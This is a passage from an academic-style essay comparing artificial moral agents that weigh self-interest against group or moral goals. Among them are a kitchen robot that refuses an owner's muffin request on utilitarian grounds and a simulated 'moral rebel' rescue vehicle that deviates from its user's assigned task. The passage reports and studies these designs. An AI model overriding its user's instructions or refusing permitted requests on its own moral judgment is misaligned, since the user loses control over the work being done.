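Other researchers write the whole decision rule themselves. In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) stored egoism, utilitarianism and two other ethical theories so that a machine could switch between them. In their example, an obese owner asks a kitchen robot for another batch of muffins. An egoist robot acting for the owner bakes them, and a utilitarian robot refuses because of the cost to the health system. The two standards stay separate, as they do for Harsanyi and Sen, and the design does not trade one off against the other.

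*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) includes a rule for conflicts. In its simulation, a rescue vehicle searches a grid containing five victims, each with a deadline. A user has told the vehicle to rescue a particular victim, but it may detect others on the way. Some squares are hazards it isn't supposed to enter.

The most elaborate version, the "dutiful" agent, detours to rescue another victim only if three conditions hold. That victim must not be in a hazard zone, and the vehicle must still have time to rescue its assigned victim, no matter how many points the detour would add. The detour must also raise the score, which gives 100 points for each person rescued and deducts points for deaths and lost time.

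The researchers ran 1,000 random scenarios in which entering a hazard took no extra time. A vehicle that obeyed its user always rescued the assigned victim. One that avoided hazards and turned aside whenever the score went up rescued the assigned victim in 51% of scenarios, while the dutiful agent did so in 81%. The dutiful agent also rescued more people on average, 1.54 against 1.36.

The vehicle has no welfare of its own, so its user's task takes the place of S. This suggests that Smith's assistant could work for the town whenever Smith's own errands would still get done on time.

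The dutiful agent also comes closer to Margolis's rule than any of the other systems. It records whether it has made an extra rescue and never makes a second one on the same mission. In Margolis's terms, its W jumps to infinity after a single gift. But Muñoz-Avila and colleagues programmed this limit rather than having the vehicle learn it from anybody's behaviour.

### A user with impulses

Learning systems can also divide a person into Thaler and Shefrin's planner and doer. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models users of online platforms as having both impulsive and reflective preferences. If the next video in a feed is tempting enough, the user watches it without thinking. Otherwise, the user's reflective preferences determine whether they carry on or do something else.

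A user may therefore watch for an hour because the videos were worth the time, or only because each one made the next hard to resist. A platform that learns from viewing time alone may confuse the two and make its users worse off, even if its operators want to help them.

This division, like Thaler and Shefrin's, doesn't separate S from G. Clara may give $20 on impulse to a fundraiser in her feed, and a platform that treated her impulses as selfish would misclassify that gift.

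### What the systems learn

The next table compares the main designs.

| | Self | Group or morality | Joining rule | Learned from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarting and colleagues | Driver's own reward | Other driver's reward | Weighted sum | The rewards and φ |
| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | Own welfare | Others' welfare, weighted by relationship | Weighted sum | Nothing yet; the weights come from simulated choices |
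| Lu and colleagues | Own payoff | Own payoff if the other player did the same | Weighted sum | Only expectations about other players |
| Tennant and colleagues | Own payoff | Other player's payoff, or a penalty for betrayal | Sum | No part of the moral reward |
| Muñoz-Avila and colleagues | The user's task | Other victims and hazard rules | Vetoes, then a score | Nothing |

In every row, the designers decided in advance what G would look like, so none of the systems could learn that someone's G was about pubs, fasting or the beauty of the park. Apart from the dutiful agent's limit of one extra rescue, none has a weight that depends on how much the person or machine has already given.

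The results also don't show that two functions work better than one, since a weighted sum is a single function. Schwarting's φ improved predictions by giving weight to the other driver's reward, which Becker's altruism would also do within one utility function. The case for keeping the terms separate must depend on what the system can do with them afterwards, such as adjusting when helping others requires a smaller sacrifice.

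### A fair test

A fair test would give a single-reward learner everything the two-part learner gets. Suppose researchers follow several hundred residents for a season as they decide how much money and time to give to the town library. They record how much good each gift would do and what each resident has already given. They also periodically ask residents which plan is best for themselves and which is best for the town.

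One learner fits a single reward to all of this, with past gifts and the wording of the question among its inputs. A second learns S and G separately and combines them with a constant weight. A third does the same but lets the weight rise with the participation ratio, g/s. The first learner's inputs must include past gifts because otherwise the third could outperform it just by having more information.

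Before using real data, the researchers should test all three learners on simulated residents whose rules they know. Some of these residents should have constant weights, to check that the third learner doesn't find a rising weight for them.

The learners should be tested on predicting what residents will do when something changes. Predicting more of the same choices would prove little, since a single function of spending, gifts and good done can reproduce the whole fair-share model. For example, the library might start letting volunteers do from home, in ten minutes, what used to take an evening. A learner that has correctly separated the burden on the resident from the good done for the town should need few or no new observations to predict who will volunteer. If the single-reward learner does just as well, the separate structure hasn't improved prediction.

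Researchers could run a similar test on language models. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) provides a possible setting, with repeated games where the profitable move conflicts with a moral duty. None of the models it tested behaved morally throughout, and they did worse when their opponents behaved badly. Researchers could train one copy of a model on a single reward and another on separate S and G rewards with a rising weight, using the same number of examples, then start both copies in a new game with equal money but different records of past giving. The copy with the rising weight should give less after a generous record, including in games that look nothing like its training. That last condition matters because, in the pricing experiment, the moral copy of GPT-4o set prices that its own formula doesn't support, even though it had done well in the prisoner's dilemma.
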